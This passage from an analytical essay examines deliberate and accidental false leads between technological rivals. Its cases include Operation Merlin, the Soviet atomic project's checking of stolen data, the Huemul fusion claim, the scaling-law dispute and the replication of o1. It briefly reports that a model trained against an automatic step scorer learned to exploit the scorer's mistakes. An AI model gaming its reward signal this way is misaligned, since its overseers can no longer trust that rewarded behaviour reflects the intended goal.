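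This programme had other causes. It was already decades old, and prominent Soviet biologists were urging the government to exploit new discoveries in genetics. Ken Alibek, who helped to run it before moving to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. They might have been just as suspicious without any false reports, in which case the deception changed nothing. But if the reports did make Soviet officials even slightly more suspicious, the operation did the United States more harm than good, because the country had given up biological weapons and would have been safer if the Soviet Union had done the same.

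### Operation Merlin

In early 2000 a Russian émigré whom the CIA called Merlin travelled to Vienna to give Iran plans for part of a nuclear weapon. Specialists at an American national laboratory had put flaws into the plans, and the CIA hoped Iranian scientists would waste time on them. AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial* reports his later testimony that he had trouble finding the Iranians' address. He eventually left the plans for them. Business Insider's *Here's The Story Of A Spectacular CIA Screw-Up*, retelling the account in James Risen's 2006 book *State of War*, says an Iranian official flew home within days, probably carrying the plans. There is no good public evidence of what Iran did next.

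Risen's sources thought the operation was reckless. Iran had capable nuclear scientists and had already obtained plans from a Pakistani scientist. It could compare those plans with the CIA's, find the flaw and keep whatever was sound. The CIA had used similar tricks against other enemies, but former officials told Risen it had never done so with a nuclear weapon.

More information came out in January 2015, when the US government tried Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer who had worked with Merlin, for leaking the operation to Risen. The jury convicted him on nine counts. emptywheel's *Walter Pincus Great Intelligence Work* (2015), a blog post on the trial record, reports evidence that bears directly on Risen's objection. The flaws held up an American laboratory team working from the same plans for only three months. Iranian scientists, with less experience, would presumably have needed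 longer. But three months is a short delay in a years-long weapons programme, and a second set of plans would have given Iran an advantage that the test did not allow for.

The CIA and the prosecutors maintained that the operation had been careful and disputed Risen's claim that the flaws were obvious. Much of the argument was about the difference between planted errors and missing parts. The CIA had told Merlin that the plans were incomplete, but not that anyone had put errors into them. Merlin noticed problems anyway, and in the version of his letter that Risen printed, he warned the Iranians that something was wrong. If he meant the missing parts, the warning could have made the offer more believable, because a real seller might hold something back until he was paid. If he meant a planted flaw, he had given the Iranians a reason to look for it.

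The trial did not settle which reading was right. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Government Calls Three Former and Current CIA Officers to Testify* reports that one CIA officer gave contradictory evidence about what Merlin knew. According to emptywheel's *DOJ Doesn’t Want You To Think CIA Doctored Evidence*, the FBI admitted that it never had a copy of the letter. Both outlets openly criticized the prosecution, and the CIA officers were defending their own work. Sworn testimony and CIA cables leave no real doubt that the operation took place, but they cannot show whether it delayed Iran.

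Exposure also created a problem for the United States. Common Dreams (2015) argued that the trial would make international nuclear inspectors re-examine American evidence against Iran, since a government that had planted false weapon plans might also have planted false proof of a weapons programme. Truthout's *CIA Tried to Give Iraq Nuclear Plans Just Like Iran* interprets one cable from the trial as a proposal to repeat the scheme with Iraq. If that reading is correct, inspectors had reason to question documents from Iraq as well.

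### Argentina's fusion announcement

In March 1951 President Juan Perón announced that a laboratory on Huemul Island in Argentina had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Ronald Richter, the physicist in charge, did not at first explain how his machine worked. Energy Encyclopedia's *Early Fusion Research* reports that later investigations could not confirm his claims. There is no sign that Perón meant to mislead foreign scientists, and Richter seems to have misled him too.

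In the United States, the news reached Lyman Spitzer, a 36-year-old astrophysicist attached to the hydrogen bomb programme. *Proyecto Huemul*, a history published by the international fusion project ITER, recounts that his father telephoned him about it shortly before a skiing holiday in Aspen. According to Energy Encyclopedia's *Stellarator Concept*, Spitzer soon decided that the claim was probably wrong, but he spent the holiday thinking about how one might really do what it described. He came up with the stellarator, a machine in which coils outside a chamber create a magnetic field that holds very hot gas away from the walls.

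On May 11, seven weeks after Perón's announcement, Spitzer described the idea to officials of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He submitted a written proposal on July 23, according to the US Department of Energy's *Origins of U.S. International Fusion Collaborations*. By the autumn of 1953 he had a machine ready for experiments. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton and Fusion Energy* says he named the effort Project Matterhorn because the idea had come to him while skiing. The project became the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which still works on fusion.

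Argentina lost money on Richter's mistake and closed his project in 1952, although a new physics institute nearby later used some of the equipment. The American programme lost almost nothing, since Spitzer never tried to copy Richter's machine. There is strong evidence that the announcement prompted Spitzer's work, as accounts from the laboratory, the government and ITER broadly agree. Its effect on fusion research as a whole is less clear, because British and Soviet physicists were already working on the problem and American scientists would probably have started within a few years anyway.

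### When a false lead helps the follower

A planted design has to be mostly sound, because an expert would otherwise reject it. The sound part is a gift to any follower that can find the flaw. Suppose that *r* is the chance that the follower repairs the design, *G* the time it then gains, and *L* the time it loses if it misses the flaw. On average,

delay = (1 − *r*) × *L* − *r* × *G*.

A follower might need 24 months to produce its own design but only 3 months to repair a flawed one it receives. The flaws in the Merlin plans delayed the American team by the same 3 months. If the follower repairs the design, it gains 21 months, and if it misses the flaw, it loses, say, 12. The deception then delays the follower on average only if the chance of repair, *r*, is below 12/33, or about 36%. If *r* is 60%, the deception speeds the follower up by almost eight months on average.

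A follower is more likely to repair a flawed design if it has skilled people, cheap tests and a second design for comparison. But a follower that already has a good design also gains less from the sound parts of another, which somewhat weakens Risen's objection to Operation Merlin. If Iran could use its Pakistani plans to find the flaw, it probably already knew much of what the CIA's version would have taught it. The most dangerous recipient would have good engineers but no design, because it could repair the plans and would learn a lot from them.

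The danger in Operation Shocker was that the follower might reach the false goal. A leader that has abandoned a line of research often knows only that its own team could not make it work with the money and methods available. If the team lacked time or ideas, a follower that believes success is possible may persist long enough to solve the problem. A claim that contradicts well-tested physics is a safer decoy in this respect, but the follower's scientists are more likely to recognize it as false.

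Spitzer's case shows that a claim may influence a follower who does not believe it. The rule for lost time starts with the chance that the follower believes the claim. That chance was low for Spitzer, but the news still turned his attention to a problem he could solve in his own way. It helped that Richter had published no design. A detailed, plausible design might have led Spitzer to spend the year testing it, as many laboratories did with cold fusion in 1989. A vague claim is therefore more likely than a detailed one to start independent work instead of sending the follower down the wrong route.

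The same rule assumes that the follower's effort is fixed. If a programme of 100 engineers moves 30 of them to a false lead, its main work loses 30. But if the claim alarms the government into hiring 40 more, and 30 people work on the false lead, the main work gains 10. Such expansion is most likely when the claim looks like a military threat, the government can find more money, and the people who assess the threat would also receive the funds. All three conditions applied to some extent in the Soviet Union in 1985. Two years later the Soviet government had cheap countermeasures and an arms agreement within reach, and it let most of the expensive projects stall.

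A rival's larger programme harms the leader only if it produces something useful. The United States had little to fear from a Soviet space laser that never reached orbit, but a good deal to fear from new Soviet nerve agents and biological weapons. A leader that wants only to waste a rival's time therefore does better with a false lead that diverts the rival's existing staff to something harmless and takes a long time to test.

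## How followers check a rival's results, and when a lie can still pay

How much time a follower loses to a false lead depends largely on how well it tests what it receives. The best-documented example is the Soviet atomic bomb project, which obtained a large amount of stolen British and American research in the 1940s. The project's managers feared that some of this research was false. Nobody has shown that any of it was, so the project also shows what a follower loses through suspicion alone.

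### Stolen data in the Soviet atomic project

The physicist Georgi Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped publishing work on uranium fission, and concluded that all three countries were secretly developing a weapon. Shamberg (2001) reports in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that the intelligence official Leonid Kvasnikov drew the same conclusion and told his officers abroad to find the laboratories. This kind of signal is hard to fake because physicists in several countries would have to stop publishing.

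In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on the report of the MAUD committee, six British physicists who had concluded that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb. Nobody in Moscow acted on it. The historian David Holloway, author of *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives two reasons in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, thought the London agents' material was so good that it might be a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, quotes a KGB officer who recalled that Beria feared the enemy wanted to draw the Soviet Union into huge spending on work "which had no future." According to a review of the book in The Independent, Beria once threatened to put an intelligence adviser and his colleagues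 "in the cellar" if the reports were disinformation.

Zhang (2023), in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, uses published Soviet documents to attribute the delay instead to Beria's worry that the matter might cause a quarrel with Britain, by then an ally. Both explanations may be right. The story of the suspected trap comes partly from intelligence officers, who had a reason to blame Beria for ignoring them, but Shamberg writes that Stalin also dismissed the first reports as disinformation.

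In May 1942 Soviet military intelligence began asking the Academy of Sciences whether the foreign research was genuine. The Academy replied that it had no information on nuclear physics abroad and thought a weapon unlikely during the war. According to Zhang, the intelligence services withheld almost all their reports until October, and The New York Review of Books notes that officials consulted several scientists that year without telling them what the spies had found.

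Soviet officials obtained a captured German officer's notebook with material on an atomic bomb, and other reports described German research. A British hoax could hardly have produced this evidence too, so it helped to settle whether the intelligence from Britain was genuine. On September 28, 1942, Stalin signed an order for scientists to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

The physicist Igor Kurchatov, who became the project's scientific director, read the stolen material that autumn. He judged that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought and that very good physicists had written the MAUD report. The Soviet Union could also compare the British figure of 25 pounds (about 11 kg) of uranium-235 with an unpublished 1941 paper in which Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kg. This agreement was weaker evidence than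 it seems, because both the British and the Soviet work drew on a 1940 paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham.

Kurchatov was still wary, and Shamberg quotes his fear that the material had been fabricated to disorient Soviet science. He sent questions back to the agents and checked their answers against Soviet calculations, as he did after asking for more detail on plutonium in April 1943. By early 1944 his laboratory had worked out that a bomb would probably need only a few kilograms of nuclear explosive, which matched the intelligence. But he could not check everything. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who spied for Moscow from the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, supplied data on how often plutonium atoms split spontaneously. These data were new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to measure.

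Kurchatov suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, but very few people knew where the ideas came from. Some colleagues admired his intuition, while others believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem. Because he could not show them the answers, they had to redo the work independently.

Kurchatov withheld the stolen results from his colleagues for secrecy, but this also made their work a better test of those results. A physicist who does not know the expected result cannot unconsciously steer towards it, whereas every laboratory that tried cold fusion knew it was supposed to find heat. The test was only partly blind, though, because Kurchatov knew the answers and chose the questions. His colleagues may therefore have neglected lines of research that the stolen papers did not mention.

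The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in the second half of 1945. Specialists at the Soviet weapons laboratory needed a large amount of calculation and experiment to confirm that it was genuine. The laboratory's research groups began work only in the spring of 1947, so much of this checking must have happened long after the description arrived. Beria was still suspicious when the Soviet bomb exploded on August 29, 1949. He telephoned a physicist who had watched an American test three years earlier and asked whether the explosion looked the same.

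### What the checking cost and what the data saved

No published figure shows how much time and work all this checking took. Almost a year passed between the arrival of the MAUD report and Stalin's order, but suspicion was probably not the main cause of the delay. The Soviet Union was fighting for survival, and even after the order the project grew slowly. By the end of April 1944, Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. Much of the repeated work was necessary anyway, because a team must be able to measure the properties of uranium itself before it can build a bomb from someone else's description.

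Khariton, who became the chief designer of the bomb, and his colleague Yuri Smirnov recalled that the decision to copy the American design slowed work on a more efficient Soviet one. The Soviet design, tested in 1951, was about half as heavy as the copy and twice as powerful.

Estimates of the time saved differ. Shamberg cites several publications that estimate the American design saved a year. Carnegie Quarterly reports that without any intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, which implies that intelligence as a whole saved two to three years. These estimates are compatible because the spies supplied much more than a design. For example, Soviet physicists had settled before the war on a reactor that used enriched uranium and water, and Zhang writes that the stolen reports led them back to graphite or heavy water.

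The participants had their own reputations to protect. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some former intelligence officers claimed that they, not the physicists, were the true fathers of the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov reject this claim in *The Khariton version*. But Khariton also acknowledged that the first Soviet bomb copied the American one, an admission that is more credible because it reduced his own credit.

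The time saved was also limited. Kurchatov originally planned to finish in 1947, but the work took two years longer even with the right design. Uranium was scarce at first, and Kurchatov thought that a hundred tons of uranium oxide that Khariton's party found in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which would be as much time as the stolen design saved.

The atomic project is a useful test of Weiss's claim that a deception would succeed even if exposed. Beria suspected a deception from the start, but the project tested the material and used it. A tractor factory might have reacted differently, because it had neither the country's best physicists nor an almost unlimited budget.

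Even a document proven genuine can be wrong. From 1945 Soviet agents reported that Los Alamos was studying a hydrogen bomb. The next year a group under Zeldovich began theoretical work on one and considered a design known as the "tube", which would use liquid deuterium. The early American design was of the same general kind and never worked, so the reports may have pointed Soviet physicists towards a dead end that the Americans had not yet recognised. Andrei Sakharov proposed a different design in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested it in 1953.

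### Checks in order of cost

A follower should normally start with the check that takes the least work, because any false claim it rules out won't need the more demanding checks. The times below are rough guesses for a large technical project.

| Check | Typical time | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical plausibility | Hours or days | Claims that contradict well-tested physics | False claims that could have been true |
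| Agreement between independent sources | Days to months | A forgery planted in one channel | Errors with a common origin; genuine reports of a bad design |
| Small replication | Weeks to months | Wrong measurements; parts that fail at once | Flaws that appear only at full size or after long use |
| Full replication | Years | Most technical flaws | Faults slower than the test; a product nobody needs |

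Plausibility checks can be very simple. Holloway recounts that Beria, visiting a plutonium plant, asked how he could know that a piece of metal was really plutonium. The physicist Anatoly Alexandrov told him to feel its warmth. When Beria objected that someone might have heated it, Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool. The absence of the expected neutrons was a similarly simple reason to doubt cold fusion. A careful deceiver will avoid claims that fail such simple checks and will instead give a wrong dimension or specify a weak alloy.

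Comparing sources works only if they are independent. Two agents who copy the same false report will agree with each other. The follower therefore needs to know how each source obtained its information, but intelligence services often hide this from the engineers who must judge the reports.

A small replication can reveal a wrong constant, but it is less useful for predicting how a full-sized machine will behave. The first Soviet experimental reactor started in December 1946 and the first production reactor in June 1948, and according to Holloway, trouble with plutonium production then forced a shutdown. Nobody had planted a flaw; large machines have problems that do not appear in small ones. A scale model of the Tu-144 would also not have revealed its cracks, which ran through metal parts many metres long.

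Flaws that appear late are harder still to detect. If chips fail at random and at a constant rate, a follower can test 100 of them for one month and expect as many failures as from one chip in 100 months. But if somebody has designed the chips to fail after four months, a one-month test will find nothing, however many chips the follower tests. To find the flaw, the follower must run the test for longer, speed up the ageing with heat or heavy use, or take a chip apart and understand the design.

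Full replication catches most of what quicker checks miss, but it uses up the time the follower hoped to save. It also cannot show that a product is worth having, as the Soviet Union found after building a supersonic airliner.

### Talk, patents and silence between rivals

If the follower cannot check a claim, it has to consider why the leader made it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis in 1982. In their model, a sender knows the true value of something and sends a message that takes no resources to send and that the receiver cannot verify. The receiver then acts. In the simplest version, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose exactly that value, but the sender wants the receiver to choose a value that is higher by a fixed amount, called the bias.

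With a small bias, the sender can credibly give a rough range but not an exact figure, because the receiver knows the sender would exaggerate it. A bias of 0.05 allows at most three ranges. At 0.25 or above, the message conveys no information, so the receiver chooses 0.5 whatever the sender says.

The extreme case is a pair of rivals with directly opposed interests. Suppose a leader could make its follower waste a year by saying "route A works". The leader would say so whenever route A was a dead end, and the follower would learn to ignore the claim. If the leader lied every time, the follower could do the opposite, so the leader would have to mix true and false claims until the follower could learn nothing from them.

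This result holds only if claims take no money or effort to make, cannot be verified and are addressed only to a rival. But companies also speak to customers and investors, who may sue if misled, and a demonstration requires hardware that works at least once. Stolen documents are especially persuasive because the thief assumes the leader wrote them for its own engineers, who need the truth. A deceiver can therefore achieve more by letting a spy steal a false plan than by announcing it.

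Patents are another signal that a rival has reason to take seriously. In *Using patents to mislead rivals*, Langinier (2005) models a race in which only the innovator knows whether its innovation can be improved. She finds that the innovator may use the decision to patent to mislead its rival. For example, if firms usually patented only inventions with little room for improvement, a rival that saw a patent might look elsewhere. A firm with a very improvable invention would then have a reason to patent it too. This deception depends on the rival seeing the patent without knowing how far the invention can be improved.

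Patents also reveal useful information, so firms may keep their best work out of them. In *Little patents and big secrets*, Anton and Yao (2004) study innovators with weak legal protection, where every disclosure helps imitators, who must infer the size of an advance from what is disclosed. In their model, innovators protect large advances mainly by secrecy. A follower that judged a leader only by its patents could therefore underestimate it, even if every patent was accurate.

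Followers can also mislead one another. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 how sensible people who decide in turn can all copy a mistake. Suppose several companies must decide, one after another, whether to adopt a technology that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier companies' decisions but not their test results. If the first two adopt, the third should adopt even if its own test is negative, because the two decisions outweigh one test. Every later company is in the same position, so its own test no longer affects its decision.

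A wrong choice can spread when companies decide in turn and each sees what earlier companies did but not what they found. If each company tosses a coin when its test leaves it evenly balanced between the options, the group settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time. If 21 companies pooled their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 3% of the time. A deceiver may therefore need to fool only the first two followers. But the resulting agreement is fragile, because the later decisions add no evidence and one good public test can reverse them.

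A firm can achieve much of what a lie would by staying silent about a dead end. In Akcigit and Liu's model, firms hide their dead ends only because they have an alternative project to work on. A project of any value, however small, is enough, because a rival stuck on the dead end cannot compete for it. Their numerical analysis suggests that even slight competition for the alternative project causes a "very large" loss to society, though this estimate comes from a model rather than from measurements of an industry.

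Secrecy can double the work wasted on a dead end. Suppose two firms are working on the same one, and each would need ten months on average to discover it, with the same chance of doing so every month. If the first to find out tells the other, both stop after five months on average, having spent ten months of work between them. If neither tells the other, they spend an average of twenty.

Drug companies reject many compounds and keep most of those failures in private records. In *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation*, Akcigit and Liu (2011) cite an industry estimate that a company tries 5,000 to 10,000 compounds to find about 250 worth testing on animals, of which about five go on to human trials. They propose that an outside body collect payments from competing firms and use the money to reward those that disclose their dead ends.

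### When the follower knows that the leader lies

In the earlier example, an announcement of success raised the follower's belief in a route from 10% to 47%. Now suppose that deceit raises the chance of a false announcement from 0.1 to 0.4, and the follower knows it. The leader still announces 80% of the routes that work. After an announcement, the follower's belief is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 18%.

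That chance is just below the 20% needed to justify spending $1 million on a route worth $5 million if it works, so the follower ignores the announcement. It ignores true announcements too, because it cannot tell them from false ones.

The follower may be able to recover the value of the rival's routes, depending on how well it can test them. Suppose a test costs $100,000, passes every working route and catches 80% of the false ones. The follower's expected profit for a hundred routes is as follows.

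| Leader's behaviour | No test available | With the $100,000 test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors only | $23 million | $28.5 million |
| Deceit that the follower does not suspect | −$4 million | $20.4 million |
| Deceit that the follower knows about | 0 | $20.4 million |

Without a test, the unsuspecting follower tries 44 routes and finds eight that work. Once it knows about the deceit, it tries none and makes nothing, as if it had no leader to follow. It no longer loses money, but it hasn't regained the $23 million it used to make. This case supports Weiss's argument most strongly.

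That argument is much weaker if tests are cheap, because the follower can test all 44 announcements and keep most of the benefit, whether or not it knows about the deceit. It would pay up to about $560,000 per test before it ignored the leader's announcements altogether. A follower that expected 17 announcements and hears 44 also has good reason to suspect deceit.

Exposed deceit helps the leader when the follower relied heavily on the leader's true results, can't easily tell them from the false ones, and has no better use for the time it would save by ignoring them all. It helps the leader less if the follower then develops something better. Soviet bomb designers already had a more efficient idea than the one they copied. If they had rejected the American papers, they might have built their first bomb later but had a good one sooner.

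Lying harms the leader when it needs to be believed. A company wants customers and investors to trust its announcements, and a government may need to convince a rival that a weapon works or that a treaty violation happened. A leader that discovers a serious danger in the technology might also want to warn its followers, but if it has deceived them before, they could take the warning for another attempt to slow them down.

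### When a lie pays

Lies work best when the leader mixes them with true announcements. In the example without a test, the follower will act on announcements as long as at least one in five is true, because a working route is worth five times the cost of trying it. The leader can therefore make almost four false announcements for each true one, even if the follower knows exactly how often it lies. At a false-announcement rate of 0.4, the share of true announcements falls just below one in five, so the follower stops acting on them. But each true announcement gives the follower a route that works.

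The lie also works better if it is expensive to test and slow to fail. In the example, once the follower knows about the deceit, a test is no longer worth buying if it costs more than about half as much as trying the route. If the failure is slow, the follower also has time to build other things on the flawed part, and may then have to replace them.

Finally, a lie is more likely to work if the target has few other sources. Suppose a follower believes a claim has an 18% chance of being true after hearing it from a known liar, and can also consult an independent source with only the ordinary error rates. The follower's estimate rises to 64% if that source confirms the claim and falls to about 5% if it says nothing. Either way, the lie loses most of its influence. False signals should do the most harm to followers that have gained the most from true ones, like the poorly informed startup in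 Awaya and Krishna's model.

The Soviet atomic project would have been hard to deceive because it had excellent physicists and several agents in the British and American programmes. A false figure would probably have worked best for the properties of plutonium, which Soviet scientists could not measure until they had made some. Even then, they would have found the error once they had an adequate sample, so the lie would have done little harm unless they had already built something expensive around the wrong number.

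## AI results that misled other laboratories without intent

Soviet physicists could not test a stolen figure for plutonium until they had made some of the metal, and AI laboratories had a similar problem in 2020. Training a very large language model cost so much that a laboratory could usually do it only once, so it had to rely on published advice about how large to make the model. The most influential advice was wrong, though the researchers who gave it believed it was correct.

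### How large to make a model

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The compute needed, measured in arithmetic operations, is roughly

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

With a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the size of a model must halve the amount of text used to train it. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how the model's error, called the loss, falls as model size and the amount of text grow. Developers can use it to find the best balance between the two.

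*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported OpenAI's experiments with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of training text only as compute to the power 0.27. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, some with over 16 billion parameters. Their three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size.

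Under OpenAI's rule, a laboratory with 100 times more compute would train a model 100^0.73 ≈ 29 times larger on about 3.5 times more text. With an exponent of 0.5, the model and the text would each grow 10 times. The difference widens with scale, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was more than 100 times larger than the largest model used to derive the rule.

DeepMind tested its own rule against Gopher, a model it had built in 2021 with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. It used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, it scored 65.1% compared with 54.4%. It also needed much less compute to run. DeepMind compared only one pair of large models and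 changed a few other training details, but it had predicted the outcome from much smaller runs.

Other laboratories had built oversized models too.

| Model | Builder | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Estimated share of compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 40% |
| Jurassic | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 40% |
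| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 65% |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | About 0 |

The last column comes from a formula that the research group Epoch AI fitted to DeepMind's results, and that Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reproduce:

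loss = 1.817 + 482 ÷ parameters^0.3478 + 2085 ÷ tokens^0.3658.

The formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher. A model with 47 billion parameters trained on 885 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with half the compute. DeepMind's original version of the formula implies that about two-thirds of Gopher's compute was wasted, so these estimates are rough.

OpenAI's rule does not fully explain the choices in the table. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Under the rule, it should have had about 360 billion parameters and been trained on about 390 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia made it far larger than that and trained it on less text than GPT-3 had been trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues note that many laboratories followed GPT-3's training setup as well as OpenAI's paper. A training set of 300 billion tokens seems to have become standard.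 The followers copied GPT-3 and went further in the wrong direction than they would have by following the rule.

OpenAI built GPT-3 on the same belief, which is good evidence that it did not intend to mislead anyone. The error also lasted because each new oversized model beat its smaller predecessors, so nobody had a failure to investigate. A check would have taken fairly little compute, since no single run in one of DeepMind's three methods used more than about half a percent of what Gopher took.

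Researchers took another two years to explain the error. DeepMind had blamed the way OpenAI lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) approximated OpenAI's setup and corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs.

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
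|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's original method | 0.84–0.86 |
| Also count the work done by the model's last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the fall in learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the other training settings to each model's size, with no fall in learning rate | 0.50–0.52 |

The starting figure is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI had adjusted its raw exponent of 0.88 for the amount of text processed at each step.

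One of these errors came from the warm-up. OpenAI raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters needs only 1 billion tokens, so its best run would have ended before the warm-up did. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past the warm-up, which made the need for text appear to grow slowly with model size.

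Pearce and Song attributed more of the error to how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI left out those that represent the vocabulary, which make up much of a small model but very little of a large one. When Pearce and Song applied this count to simulated small models based on DeepMind's formula, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Both teams found that changing how the learning rate was lowered had little effect. DeepMind had corrected the rule, but it had largely misidentified the cause of the error.

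OpenAI's rule stood for 26 months, from January 2020 to March 2022, but followers lost much less time. If a large three-month training run wastes half its compute, the laboratory loses about six weeks per model. It also pays more to run the model for as long as the model is in use. But the 2020 paper also established that loss falls predictably with scale, which probably saved followers more time than they lost to the wrong exponent. The mistake also hurt OpenAI, so it gained little or no lead from it.

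The dispute is over, and developers now often depart from Chinchilla's ratio on purpose. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A developer that expects heavy use can instead train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model costs less to run.

### Guessing how o1 worked

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. It was strong evidence that such a model was possible. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, but kept the rest of the training method secret. It published eight examples of o1's full reasoning but hid most of the rest.

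*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how one group, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, interpreted this evidence in the first 26 days. The group counted words and lines in the eight examples and asked two doctoral students in mathematics to map the argument. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" showed where o1 had dropped one approach and tried another. The group thought this looked like tree search, in which a program explores branching lines of reasoning and goes back when one fails. The program has to identify bad steps to decide when to go back, so the group also trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of just the final answer.

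These inferences were reasonable, but none was tested against o1 itself. The group also tried letting the model choose when to backtrack, setting two models to debate, and having people write out their thinking in full. Training on only 327 examples that included mistakes and corrections raised the model's score on a mathematics test by about 8 percentage points over ordinary training. The group called this approach the most crucial part of o1 that it had decoded, but conceded that it lacked the evidence to confirm its account of how o1's long reasoning worked.

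By November the group had changed course. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) reports better results than o1-preview, the early version of o1, through simple *distillation*, training one AI model on the outputs of another. It also proposes a 100-point checklist for rating how openly groups described their attempts to reproduce o1, which suggests that followers had trouble learning from one another as well as from OpenAI.

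In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes training a first model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for a correct final answer and the required format. The method needed neither tree search nor step scores. For each question the model produced 16 answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The final R1 model reached 79.8%, about the same as o1's 79.2%.

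DeepSeek lists process reward models and tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. With process reward models, it found that the steps in general reasoning were hard to define and to mark as right or wrong. A model trained against an automatic step scorer also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Tree search was difficult because a sentence can continue in thousands of ways, while a chess player has only a few dozen legal moves. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, adds that the search depended on a second model to judge unfinished answers, and that DeepSeek found this model hard to train.

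The case that OpenAI's earlier papers misled these groups, rather than that the groups guessed wrongly, is strongest for step scores. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported that scoring each step picked out correct mathematical solutions better than scoring the final answer, and OpenAI released the data. Qin and colleagues cite that work and trained one of their starting models on the data. DeepSeek also cites it as a reason to think the method sensible. But Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among finished solutions. They did not claim that the scores would work as rewards in large-scale training, where DeepSeek had trouble.

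Tree search was mostly the followers' own guess. Qin and colleagues derived it from the sample reasoning and drew on a long tradition of game-playing programs. OpenAI's statement about reinforcement learning hinted at the method that DeepSeek later used but left out the details. OpenAI's earlier papers probably made step scores more attractive, but its silence about the method seems to have mattered more. There is no sign that OpenAI published them to mislead anyone.

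The other laboratories may not have guessed wrongly. OpenAI has never published o1's full method, so outsiders cannot rule out that it used step scores. DeepSeek showed only that a laboratory could match o1 without them, and warned that its own failures did not prove the methods unworkable.

A small group could also have tried the simple method and wrongly rejected it. DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on AIME in its first experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and succeeded only after moving to larger ones. According to a later section of the same report, however, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, already specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% after similar training, against 7.9% for the standard version. DeepSeek's wording leaves unclear whether it ran this experiment before o1 appeared or only chose a model released before then. If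 it ran the experiment before o1 appeared, it had found the basic method without o1's example.

About four months passed between o1's announcement and DeepSeek's report. Under the rule for lost time, a group that spent half its effort on step scores and tree search throughout that period lost about two months. The Shanghai group lost less, because it had turned to distillation by November. DeepSeek, the best-known follower, does not say how long its failed attempts took, so its lost time cannot be estimated. Its report of those attempts spared other groups some of the silent duplication that Akcigit and Liu describe.

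### Random rewards that improved a model

DeepSeek's success encouraged many researchers to look for better ways to train models by rewarding correct answers. They often tested their ideas on Qwen models, which anyone could download and which responded well to this training. In June 2025 a group based mainly at the University of Washington reported that some of these models also improved when the rewards were meaningless.

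In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

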